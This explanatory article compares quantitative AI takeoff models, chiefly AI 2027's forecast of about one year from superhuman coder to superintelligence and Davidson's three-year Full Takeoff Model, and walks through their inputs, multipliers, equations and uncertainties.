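# AI 2027's takeoff model compared with other quantitative takeoff models

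## What takeoff models measure

Takeoff is the period between AI that automates much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff models estimate how long that period will last, whereas timeline forecasts predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. Two forecasters can agree that AI will match the best human programmers in 2030 and still disagree about whether superintelligence will follow within months or decades.

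One widely discussed estimate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario, puts the median time from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about one year. An SC is AI that does the coding work of the best human coder at an AI company, much faster and in many copies. ASI is AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Two years earlier, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a median of about three years for takeoff. He timed a different stretch of AI development, and his model had different inputs.

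### The inputs to AI progress

Training an AI system means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, which takes a vast amount of arithmetic. Researchers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The number a company can afford depends on its budget and its chips. *GATE* (2025), a paper on a growth model built by the research group Epoch AI, puts the price of an Nvidia H100 chip at about $30,000 and its speed at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a dollar of hardware buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Large clusters cost more per operation because they also need cooling, power and fast connections between chips. If the whole world expands its computing capacity at once, the price rises further as chip factories reach their limits.

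Software, the other half of the process, consists of the algorithms and data that turn computation into capability, from the design of the neural network to the filtering of its training text. Research labour is the work of the people who design better chips and find better training methods. It raises capability indirectly, by letting each dollar buy more computation or each operation produce more capability.

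Davidson multiplies these quantities together. The effective compute in the largest training run equals software efficiency, times FLOP per dollar, times dollars spent.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson illustrates this by supposing that one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Tripling the computation as well would bring the total to 3 × 10²⁶, thirty times the effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run with 2020 software. Research would account for a factor of ten and hardware for a factor of three. Forecasters usually count such gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because these can be added, and a thirtyfold gain is about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

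The measure is attractive because it puts new algorithms and new data centres on the same scale, but nobody observes software efficiency directly. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates. Its best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A widely used estimate from 2024 was threefold a year.

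Using a single efficiency factor also poses a conceptual problem, because it implies that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore come from larger training runs, which increase the benefit of older inventions. That would matter a great deal in a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips. *GATE* also notes that one number cannot distinguish an improvement that reduces the compute needed for familiar tasks from one that makes new tasks possible.

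### Training, inference and experiments

A company uses training compute once to produce a model, and can then copy the finished weights as often as it likes. It uses inference compute every time the model runs. The two can partly replace each other, because a model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that answers immediately. *GATE* estimates that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, but only over a limited range, so some tasks will still require training a larger model.

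Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at an AI company in which one large training run uses most of the chips and teams of researchers share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller tests in between to find bugs. Researchers then test the promising ideas at larger scale and use the best ones in the main run. The larger tests are necessary because many improvements that work in small models turn out to work less well in large ones.

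AI agents and experiments compete for the same chips. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's full definition, a company with a superhuman coder can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its top coder. This gives the company far more research labour but no more chips for experiments. How much faster its research goes depends on how far the extra labour can make up for limited experiments, which is one of the hardest questions in the field.

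### The feedback loop

AI research consists largely of thinking and programming, which AI systems increasingly do. Better AI therefore speeds up the research that produces the next AI, which speeds up research further. An account of Davidson's model on the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces a worked example of how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that by the time AI can do all human cognitive work, the easy discoveries have been made and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. The human researchers would need two centuries to do it. But a company that had just trained such an AI on 10³² FLOP over four months could use a tenth of that computing power to run about 100 million copies, which would do 4 million researcher-years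 of work in less than a month.

The example includes both forces that determine the shape of a takeoff. AI adds research labour, but each further improvement needs more research than the last. If labour grows faster than the difficulty, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the one before. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when it happens on a fixed stock of chips. If the difficulty grows faster, AI still speeds up progress, but the effect fades. Models represent this balance with a single number, *r*, the returns to software research, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. The example also favours the loop by assuming that 100 million researchers can divide up the work without getting in each other's way or waiting for chips.

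In autumn 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, and now expect AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher to arrive in 2027. This estimate does not show whether progress will keep accelerating. A constant 1.7-fold speedup would bring every later milestone forward, but progress would keep accelerating only if the speedup grew faster than the work got harder.

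Loops also differ in how much of the world they include. Better software gets more out of every chip a company already owns, almost immediately. Better chip designs help only as factories produce new chips. The economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more AI, is slower still. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes only the software loop and holds training compute constant. Davidson includes all three loops. GATE focuses mainly on the economic loop, according to Epoch AI's documentation of the model.

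### The models and their end points

The comparison also includes two other sets of calculations. The research organisation Forethought published analyses of a software intelligence explosion by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in March 2025 and by Davidson and Houlden in August 2025. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the separate timeline and takeoff calculations behind *AI 2027* with a single model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised that model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August 2026. The revised model gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability because it accounts for companies having to train a model before they benefit from better software.

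| Model | Authors | Purpose | Main output | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast (April 2025) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Estimate how fast software progress alone could lead to superintelligence | Median of about 1 year | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Davidson, Open Philanthropy | Time the approach to AI that can do all cognitive work | Median of about 3 years | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of them |
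| GATE (March 2025) | Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI | Simulate the effects of AI automation on the world economy | Paths of output, investment and automation over time | No official start; automation rises once effective compute passes a threshold | AI can do every economically useful task |
| Forethought analyses (March and August 2025) | Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden | Judge whether AI research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and how far | Likelihood, speed and size of a software intelligence explosion | Full automation of AI research | No set capability; the measure is the amount of progress |
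| AI Futures Model (December 2025, revised August 2026) | AI Futures Project | Forecast AI milestones and takeoff together | Probabilities for milestone dates and for the length of takeoff | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence |

Davidson's three years start with AI that is much weaker than a superhuman coder. This AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the switch profitably within a year if they gave it priority. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual work, such as a plumber interpreting what they see, so Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase of "tasks" as "jobs" is a little loose. Davidson estimates that AI at this level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The period ends when AI could take over all cognitive tasks and there is enough computing power to replace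 everyone who does them. In his simulations, the median time between these two points is 2.9 years, with 10% of runs taking less than 0.8 years and 10% taking more than 12.5.

Davidson's median takeoff time depends on where he starts measuring. It rises from 2.9 to 4.3 years when he counts only tasks in software and hardware research, although the simulations are the same. AI research is probably easier to automate than the economy at large, so AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier and takeoff is measured from an earlier date.

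Kokotajlo and Lifland measure a later period of AI progress than Davidson does. They start with a superhuman coder, which has already mastered a large part of AI research, and end with superintelligence, well past Davidson's endpoint of AI that equals human professionals. Assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

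The two forecasts share the last stretch, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used "takeoff" for this interval. Davidson chose an earlier one because he thought more of the disagreement about speed lay there, but he guesses that Bostrom's would take less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates leave nine months between an AI that does the whole job of the best human researcher and superintelligence. The starting points are not identical, since AI could surpass every AI researcher and still be poor at other kinds of work. Still, the one-year and three-year forecasts nearly agree on the interval they share.

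The AI Futures Model starts takeoff at the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff without the thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers required of a superhuman coder. The AC will normally come before the superhuman coder, so a takeoff counted from it is longer by definition. When the AI Futures Project compared the new model with the old one, it counted takeoff from the superhuman coder in both.

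Some of these models are not meant for the period after AI has fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Project points out that the Full Takeoff Model and GATE both produce results for that period, but that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model it well. Davidson lists his focus on the approach to human-level AI as a limitation of his framework, and his guess of less than a year for what follows is a side result. GATE measures capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the model cannot represent AI that is better than people at everything. Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own expectations.

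The other models are meant to cover this period, but their developers are not much more confident about it. Kokotajlo calls the AI Futures Model the best available account of an intelligence explosion, but trusts it less for takeoff speed than for dates. In December 2025, he and Lifland added a disclaimer to their *AI 2027* forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

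## AI 2027: human research time divided by a speedup

For each stage of takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, and how much faster the research would go with it. Dividing the research time by the speedup gives the calendar time.

The stages lie between four milestones: the superhuman coder (SC), the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). An SAR does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, much faster and in many copies. An SIAR exceeds the best human AI researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that gap in doublings of the value of a researcher's work. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, the gap would be two doublings. An SIAR's work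 would then be four doublings above the best researcher's, or worth sixteen times as much.

AI 2027 estimates the human-only time for a stage by imagining that a company has just built an AI at the lower milestone but may not use it for research. The company's human researchers have to reach the next milestone on their own. They get no new colleagues or chips, and they cannot do a larger training run than the one that produced the existing AI.

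The speedup is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so dividing human research time by a speedup works only if both numbers refer to the same problems. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they do, because the multiplier compares AI with humans at the same stage of research. The human-only times account for the growing difficulty by lengthening from one stage to the next. Lifland said that the separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive mistakenly treated a twofold multiplier as a doubling of the usual rate of software progress, regardless of how many easy discoveries had already been made.

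### From 118 years to ten months

The table gives the inputs, the calendar time their median values imply, and the median that Kokotajlo and Lifland published from their simulation.

| Stage | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Calculated calendar years | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
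| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The multiplier rises during each stage, because the company puts better AI to work as it goes. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so that the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work. Halfway from SC to SAR it is about 11, not 15. If a stage takes H human-only years and the multiplier rises from m to M, adding up the time for every small step gives:

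calendar years = (H/m) × (1 − m/M) / ln(M/m)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. H/m is the time the stage would take if the multiplier never rose, and the remaining factor accounts for its rise. From SC to SAR, H/m is 4/5, or 0.8 years, and the rising multiplier halves that to 0.40. From SAR to SIAR, H/m is 19/25, or 0.76 years, which falls to 0.30. From SIAR to ASI, H/m is 95/250, or 0.38 years, which falls to 0.16.

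Two of the results match the published medians. The calculated 0.40 years from SC to SAR is higher than the published 0.3 because it ignores the 15% chance that the stage takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the calendar time to 0.34. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they interpolate the multiplier "over time", which is ambiguous, but the matching results show that it rises exponentially with the share of work done. If it rose exponentially with calendar time instead, the two later stages would take only 0.19 and 0.11 years.

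In total, the speedups reduce 118 years of human research to about ten months. The published median time from SC to ASI is longer, at thirteen months, because the simulation draws each human-only time at random from a distribution with a long tail of high values. The median of the total therefore exceeds the sum of the medians.

The stage from SC to SAR contains 4 of the 118 human-only years but takes nearly half of the ten months, because AI speeds up research least at the start. The median therefore depends more on the smaller early inputs than on the largest ones, the 95 years and the 2,000-fold multiplier. Halving the multiplier at ASI to 1,000 would add just over two weeks.

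The story in *AI 2027* runs slightly faster than the forecast and reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median date. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast helped place the milestones relative to one another but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Changing the speed of takeoff in the story would have required a lot of rewriting.

### Estimating the human-only years

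The 4-year estimate from SC to SAR combines four possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, because people have often misjudged which skills are hard to automate. They give 25% to the case where the AI only needs new training tasks that require no more computation than the old ones, which would take humans about 2 years. Another 30% goes to the case where the new training needs more computation than the company has, so researchers must first make training more efficient. The remaining 30% goes to the case where the obstacle is scientific. For example, researchers may not yet know how to grade research well enough to train an AI on it, whereas a computer can check whether code passes its tests. They estimate about 5 years for each of the last two cases, with a range of 2 to 15. They expect years rather than decades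 because AI researchers overcame many similar obstacles in the past decade.

The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from a formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of cumulative research effort improves the AI's research ability by a constant factor. The step from SAR to SIAR is, by definition, twice as large as the step from an automated median researcher to SAR, so it takes twice as many doublings. They measure effort in years of research at the 2025 rate, and suppose that about 10 such years will have accumulated when AI matches the median researcher. Humans would then need about 5 more to reach SAR, for a total of 15. Going from 10 to 15 is log₂(15/10), or 0.58 doublings. SIAR is therefore 1.17 doublings beyond SAR:

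15 × 2^(2 × log₂(15/10)) − 15 = 15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result is very sensitive to the 5-year figure, which is a guess with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 at 1 year, 60 at 10 years and about 390 at 25 years. The results at 1 and 25 years almost match the published interval of 2.3 to 380. Kokotajlo and Lifland also inferred from these numbers that returns to software research, *r*, were about 4, although the AI Futures Project later reported that the model had used 2.77 and 1.56 at different points.

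Lifland expressed the distance from SIAR to ASI in jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. The clearest derivation is in Lifland's comment on a critical essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. An SIAR is superhuman relative to one company's staff. Lifland allowed 0.75 of a jump to reach the same standard relative to the whole field, and another 0.5 to extend that superiority from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. Lifland then raised the total from 1.25 to 1.5 because returns to research should fall as software improves. The formula gives about 80 years with median inputs, and the median is 95 years in the simulation, which varies all the inputs together.

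The forecast depends heavily on the half jump for generality, which has little support. When a reader of the essay objected that this step seemed under-argued, one of the forecast's authors agreed and said the team had not got around to justifying it. The reasoning was that an AI able to manage long and varied research projects would have skills that transfer to other fields, and that an AI able to learn from very little data could quickly pick up whatever knowledge it lacked.

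### Estimating the multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. To estimate the overall effect, they listed the ways in which almost unlimited coding would help a company make better use of its chips:

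- Giving most of the chips to the most important project for a while, since new code would be ready as soon as an experiment finished: 1.5 to 3 times faster.
- Running smaller experiments where possible: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Catching bugs early and stopping experiments that have already given their answer: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Testing more variables at once: 1.1 to 1.5 times.
- Blind spots shared by identical copies of one AI: a factor of 0.8 to 1, which slows research down.

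Multiplying these guesses gives 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The same procedure gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and used two other methods instead, which gave 26 and 24. If the multiplier still rose tenfold from SAR to SIAR and eightfold from SIAR to ASI, starting from 417 instead of 25 would cut the calculated takeoff from ten months to about eleven weeks.

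The estimate of 26 begins with a company whose employees all work 30 times as fast, so each has a thirtieth as much computation per hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland had asked six AI safety researchers how a tenfold cut in computation would affect research, and the median answer was that it would run at 60% of its current speed. They lowered this to 40% because they assumed that work at leading companies depends more on computation, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold cut, though their formula gives 26%. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity.

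The factor of 2.5 comes from another small survey. Eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters, estimated how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best one than if all were as good as the median one. The median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, assuming that a real company, with its mix of abilities, is about halfway between those two cases.

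The estimate of 24 comes from interviews with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked them to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5 as the central answer. They doubled it because only about half of current progress comes from software, then multiplied by 2.5 because the question was about copies of ordinary employees rather than the best ones.

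The close agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include a factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Forethought also cautions that it found its five interviewees through its own professional networks and that their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

When the five interviewed researchers estimated the speedup from each source separately, their answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of the total. This suggests that estimating by component inflates the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland abandoned the component method for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) but kept it for the superhuman coder (SC), where takeoff is slowest. If the multiplier at SC were 2.5 instead of 5, the stage from SC to SAR would take about 0.63 years instead of 0.40.

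No survey can directly measure research ability beyond the best human, so the last two multipliers are extrapolations. The eight respondents attributed a 3.25-fold difference between their median and best colleagues to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An SIAR is two such steps above an SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Going from SIAR to ASI takes 1.25 of these tenfold jumps, which would multiply it by another 18, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced that factor to 8 because returns to research should fall. They see no sign that research taste levels off among the best humans, and infer that AI could go far beyond them.

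Other forecasters mostly questioned the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked four professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch for estimates, and their median time from SC to SAR was 0.55 years. Three of them also estimated the stage from SAR to SIAR. Their medians were 11.5 years for humans alone, less than the forecast's 19, and one year with AI help. This implies an average speedup of about 12 during this stage, compared with 64 in the calculation above. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* also thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and expected a somewhat slower takeoff on balance.

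### The tail beyond 2100

The 80% interval for ASI, from June 2027 to after 2100, reflects the wide spread in human-only times. At the low end of their intervals, SAR to SIAR takes 2.3 human-only years and SIAR to ASI takes 2.4, which the multipliers reduce to about two weeks and less than two days. At the high end, the same stages take 380 and a million human-only years, which the multipliers reduce to about six years and almost 1,700 years.

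Numbers this large arise because the number of jumps to ASI is an exponent in the formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the number of jumps is 0.3 to 7.5. With the other inputs at their medians, 7.5 jumps require nearly 15,000 human-only years, and less favourable values for those inputs make the figure far higher. They think the million-year figure is probably too high, but say progress could conceivably slow dramatically without more training compute.

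The published chart makes the forecast's long tail easy to miss. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the curve for ASI seems to reach zero around the start of 2032, though its 90th percentile is after 2100. Commenters explained that the chart shows probability per year, which falls below 1% but stays above zero for so long that the remaining years add up to more than 10%.

### Growing compute, uncertain multipliers and a ceiling

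Jurkovic and Lifland write in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the notes to the published code, that they had no time to include growth in training compute or uncertainty about the multipliers.

Leaving out compute growth makes little difference to a takeoff that lasts a few months. It matters much more in the slow runs of the simulation, where a company would work for decades with the chips it had in March 2027. New chips would speed up many of those runs. The AI Futures Project says this is why its replacement model, which includes compute growth, puts less probability on very slow takeoffs.

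Every run also uses the same multipliers, so the published interval reflects only the uncertainty about human-only times. The estimated multiplier of 26 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had a 90% interval from 8 to 139. If later multipliers increased by the same proportions, a SAR multiplier of 8 would lengthen the calculated takeoff from ten months to about two years, and a multiplier of 139 would shorten it to less than four months.

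The calculation has no explicit software ceiling. In the formula, more research always produces more ability, though each gain takes more research than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that the multiplier must level off somewhere, and guess that this happens well above 1,000. They allowed for diminishing returns only by adjusting two inputs by hand, the number of jumps to ASI and the final multiplier. If the best possible software on a fixed stock of chips fell short of superintelligence, takeoff would stop, but the formula can represent this only as an extremely long last stage.

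### Why use named milestones?

The usual alternative is to fit an economic model to past progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider such models informative but doubt that they can predict new kinds of ability. Data on past software progress mostly show how much less computation a new algorithm needs to match an old system, not how much the old algorithm would need to match the new system. Sometimes no amount would be enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland's example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the top chess engines.

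Named milestones let forecasters ask what a superhuman coder would still be unable to do and what it would take to train the missing skill. Forecasters can also include a 15% chance that nothing is missing, which a smooth curve through past data can't represent.

Hardly any of the method's inputs come from data. Nobody has measured the human-only times, and nobody is likely to, since a company with a superhuman coder will use it. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was the difficulty of knowing how to even ask about these times. Kokotajlo supplied some of the times, and Lifland extrapolated to the others. They did not have time to estimate every input independently.

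*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the forecast the best-researched argument for short timelines, but objects that its guesses mostly depend on one another, so confidence in the result should be much lower than confidence in any one step. The formula for the human-only years illustrates this. If humans would need 10 years instead of 5 to get from an automated median researcher to SAR, the stage from SAR to SIAR takes 60 human-only years instead of 19, and the stage from SIAR to ASI takes about 560 instead of 80. Even with the stage from SC to SAR unchanged, the calculated takeoff grows from ten months to well over two years.

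Verbal definitions can also be misunderstood. The essay's author argued that if a superhuman AI researcher had to master every activity involved in building better models, 1.5 to 10 years was unreasonably short for humans to get there from SC. A commenter replied that such an AI would have to beat humans at basically everything except vision. This surprised the essay's author, who thought the milestone's name suggested a much narrower set of skills. Lifland explained that the milestone should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research abilities, except possibly collecting data.

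## The Full Takeoff Model: automating tasks as effective compute grows

The Full Takeoff Model calculates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defines the distance as how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do a fifth of them. The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. It increases during takeoff because AI does more of the research on software and chips.

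The Full Takeoff Model automates tasks a few at a time, whereas AI 2027's model moves between four named milestones. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the simulation.

### The loop

The simulation repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
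2. It works out what share of cognitive tasks AI of that size can do, and checks that there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. The supply of chips is rarely the limit.
3. It gives those tasks to AI and moves the people who did them to the remaining tasks. It does this separately for software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy.
4. It calculates what everyone produces. Research makes software and chips more efficient, and a larger economy spends more on chips, so the next training run is larger.

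Davidson's best guess is that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after training on 10³² effective FLOP and all of them after 10³⁶, where effective FLOP means the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms. The 10³⁶ figure builds on Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated training requirements from comparisons with brains and other biological systems. As of July 2022, the largest publicly known training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model makes research tasks slightly easier to automate than others, so AI that can do 20% of tasks in the economy might do 40% of those in research.

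### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between these two training requirements. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The full *Takeoff speeds report* collects the evidence, all of it weak. One comparison is between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much effective compute to train. Davidson's rough sense is that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 4.5 IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times larger might add about 110 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much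 training compute, which would put the gap at about two orders of magnitude.

The brain comparison assumes that ability lies on a single scale, which is doubtful for machines. Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator can. If AI has similarly lopsided strengths, it could automate 20% of tasks long before the rest, making the gap wide. But companies may find it hard to hand over part of a job without reorganising all of it. AI would then automate little until it could do nearly everything, and the gap would be narrow.

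To see how the gap determines the length of takeoff, suppose first that AI does none of the research. Davidson estimates that the largest training run would then grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while companies devote a rising share of the world's chips to it. Growth would slow to about 0.4 once that share could rise no further, by which time the rising share would have contributed about one order of magnitude. A gap of four therefore takes (4 − 1)/0.4, or 7.5 years. The same speeds give these times for other gaps:

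| Effective FLOP gap | Orders of magnitude | Years without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 100 million | 8 | 17.5 |

Narrow gaps are quick to cross because spending alone can cover most of the distance. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one company buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC and makes its next training run a hundred times larger. That purchase would be enough to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude.

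### The equations

The model needs a rule for how much people and AI produce together when each does part of the work. In its simplest version, output is:

Y = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

K is equipment, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. The exponent α is the share of all tasks that need equipment instead of thought. Davidson puts it at 50% in the economy, 30% in hardware research and zero in software research. When f is 0, cognitive output depends entirely on people, whose numbers grow slowly. As f rises towards 1, output depends increasingly on effective compute, which grows fast.

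AI's contribution to the growth of output is (1 − α) × f × the growth rate of C. Suppose effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. Once AI does a quarter of the tasks in software research, it adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research input, as much as Davidson expects from hiring and spending. AI also overtakes human investment at about a quarter of tasks in hardware research, and at about 45% in chip production, where equipment matters more.

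This version is too optimistic, because it lets unlimited AI labour on some tasks make up for any shortage of people on others. The simulation itself uses a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, an economist's measure of how easily one input replaces another. Without equipment, it can be written like this:

Y = [(1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ + f × (A/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is AI labour, and ρ sets how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. If AI only matches what people produced on each task, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), because the same people now work on fewer tasks. If AI labour is unlimited, the second term disappears and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

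Equipment also limits the gains from automation. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour on every cognitive task, with no new equipment, would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the relevant equipment is the chips available for experiments.

A second equation turns research into progress:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

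Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times, where *r* is about 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Because efficiency depends on cumulative research, a burst of new funding speeds up progress only gradually. If annual spending on hardware research went from growing 5% a year to growing 17%, cumulative research would take about eight years to reach 10% annual growth.

### From twelve years to three

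The full simulation includes delays and bottlenecks missing from the simple calculation. With best-guess inputs, takeoff takes about 12 years without AI help and about 5 years with it.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Some combinations imply that AI should already be more capable than it is. For example, if AI needed only 10³⁰ effective FLOP to do all tasks and the gap were eight orders of magnitude, AI could do 20% of tasks with 10²² FLOP, which companies had already passed. The simulation redraws such combinations, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about 4 years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work lowers the median takeoff to about 3 years.

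The median of 2.9 years hides how uneven the pace is. The table shows median doubling times at different distances from full automation.

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

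Davidson thinks world output grows too fast in the model, because the model assumes that companies deploy AI as soon as it is profitable. His own forecast has the same three-year median as the simulations but a wider spread. He gives a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than about four months, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and a 10% chance to one of more than 20 years. The corresponding figures in the simulations are 0.8 and 12.5 years.

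The training requirement for full automation affects takeoff speed more than any other input. If it is low, the gap can't be wide, and companies will start to cross it while they can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips they use for one training run. The gap has the second-largest effect, followed by the effort researchers waste by working in parallel and the returns to software research. Three other inputs also matter: how much easier research is to automate than other work, how much unautomated tasks slow research, and how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

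If the training requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes AI useful for research earlier. Takeoff then lasts longer, but full automation arrives sooner.

### After full automation

Davidson guesses that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, because software was already improving quickly. Human researchers were doubling its efficiency about once a year, so he expects the first doubling with more than ten times their labour to take a month or less. Progress before AI help is slower in the simulation, with a doubling every two and a half years, so a tenfold increase in research speed would make the first doubling take three months. Faster hardware research would also shorten the transition, since AI would have been improving chip design for years.

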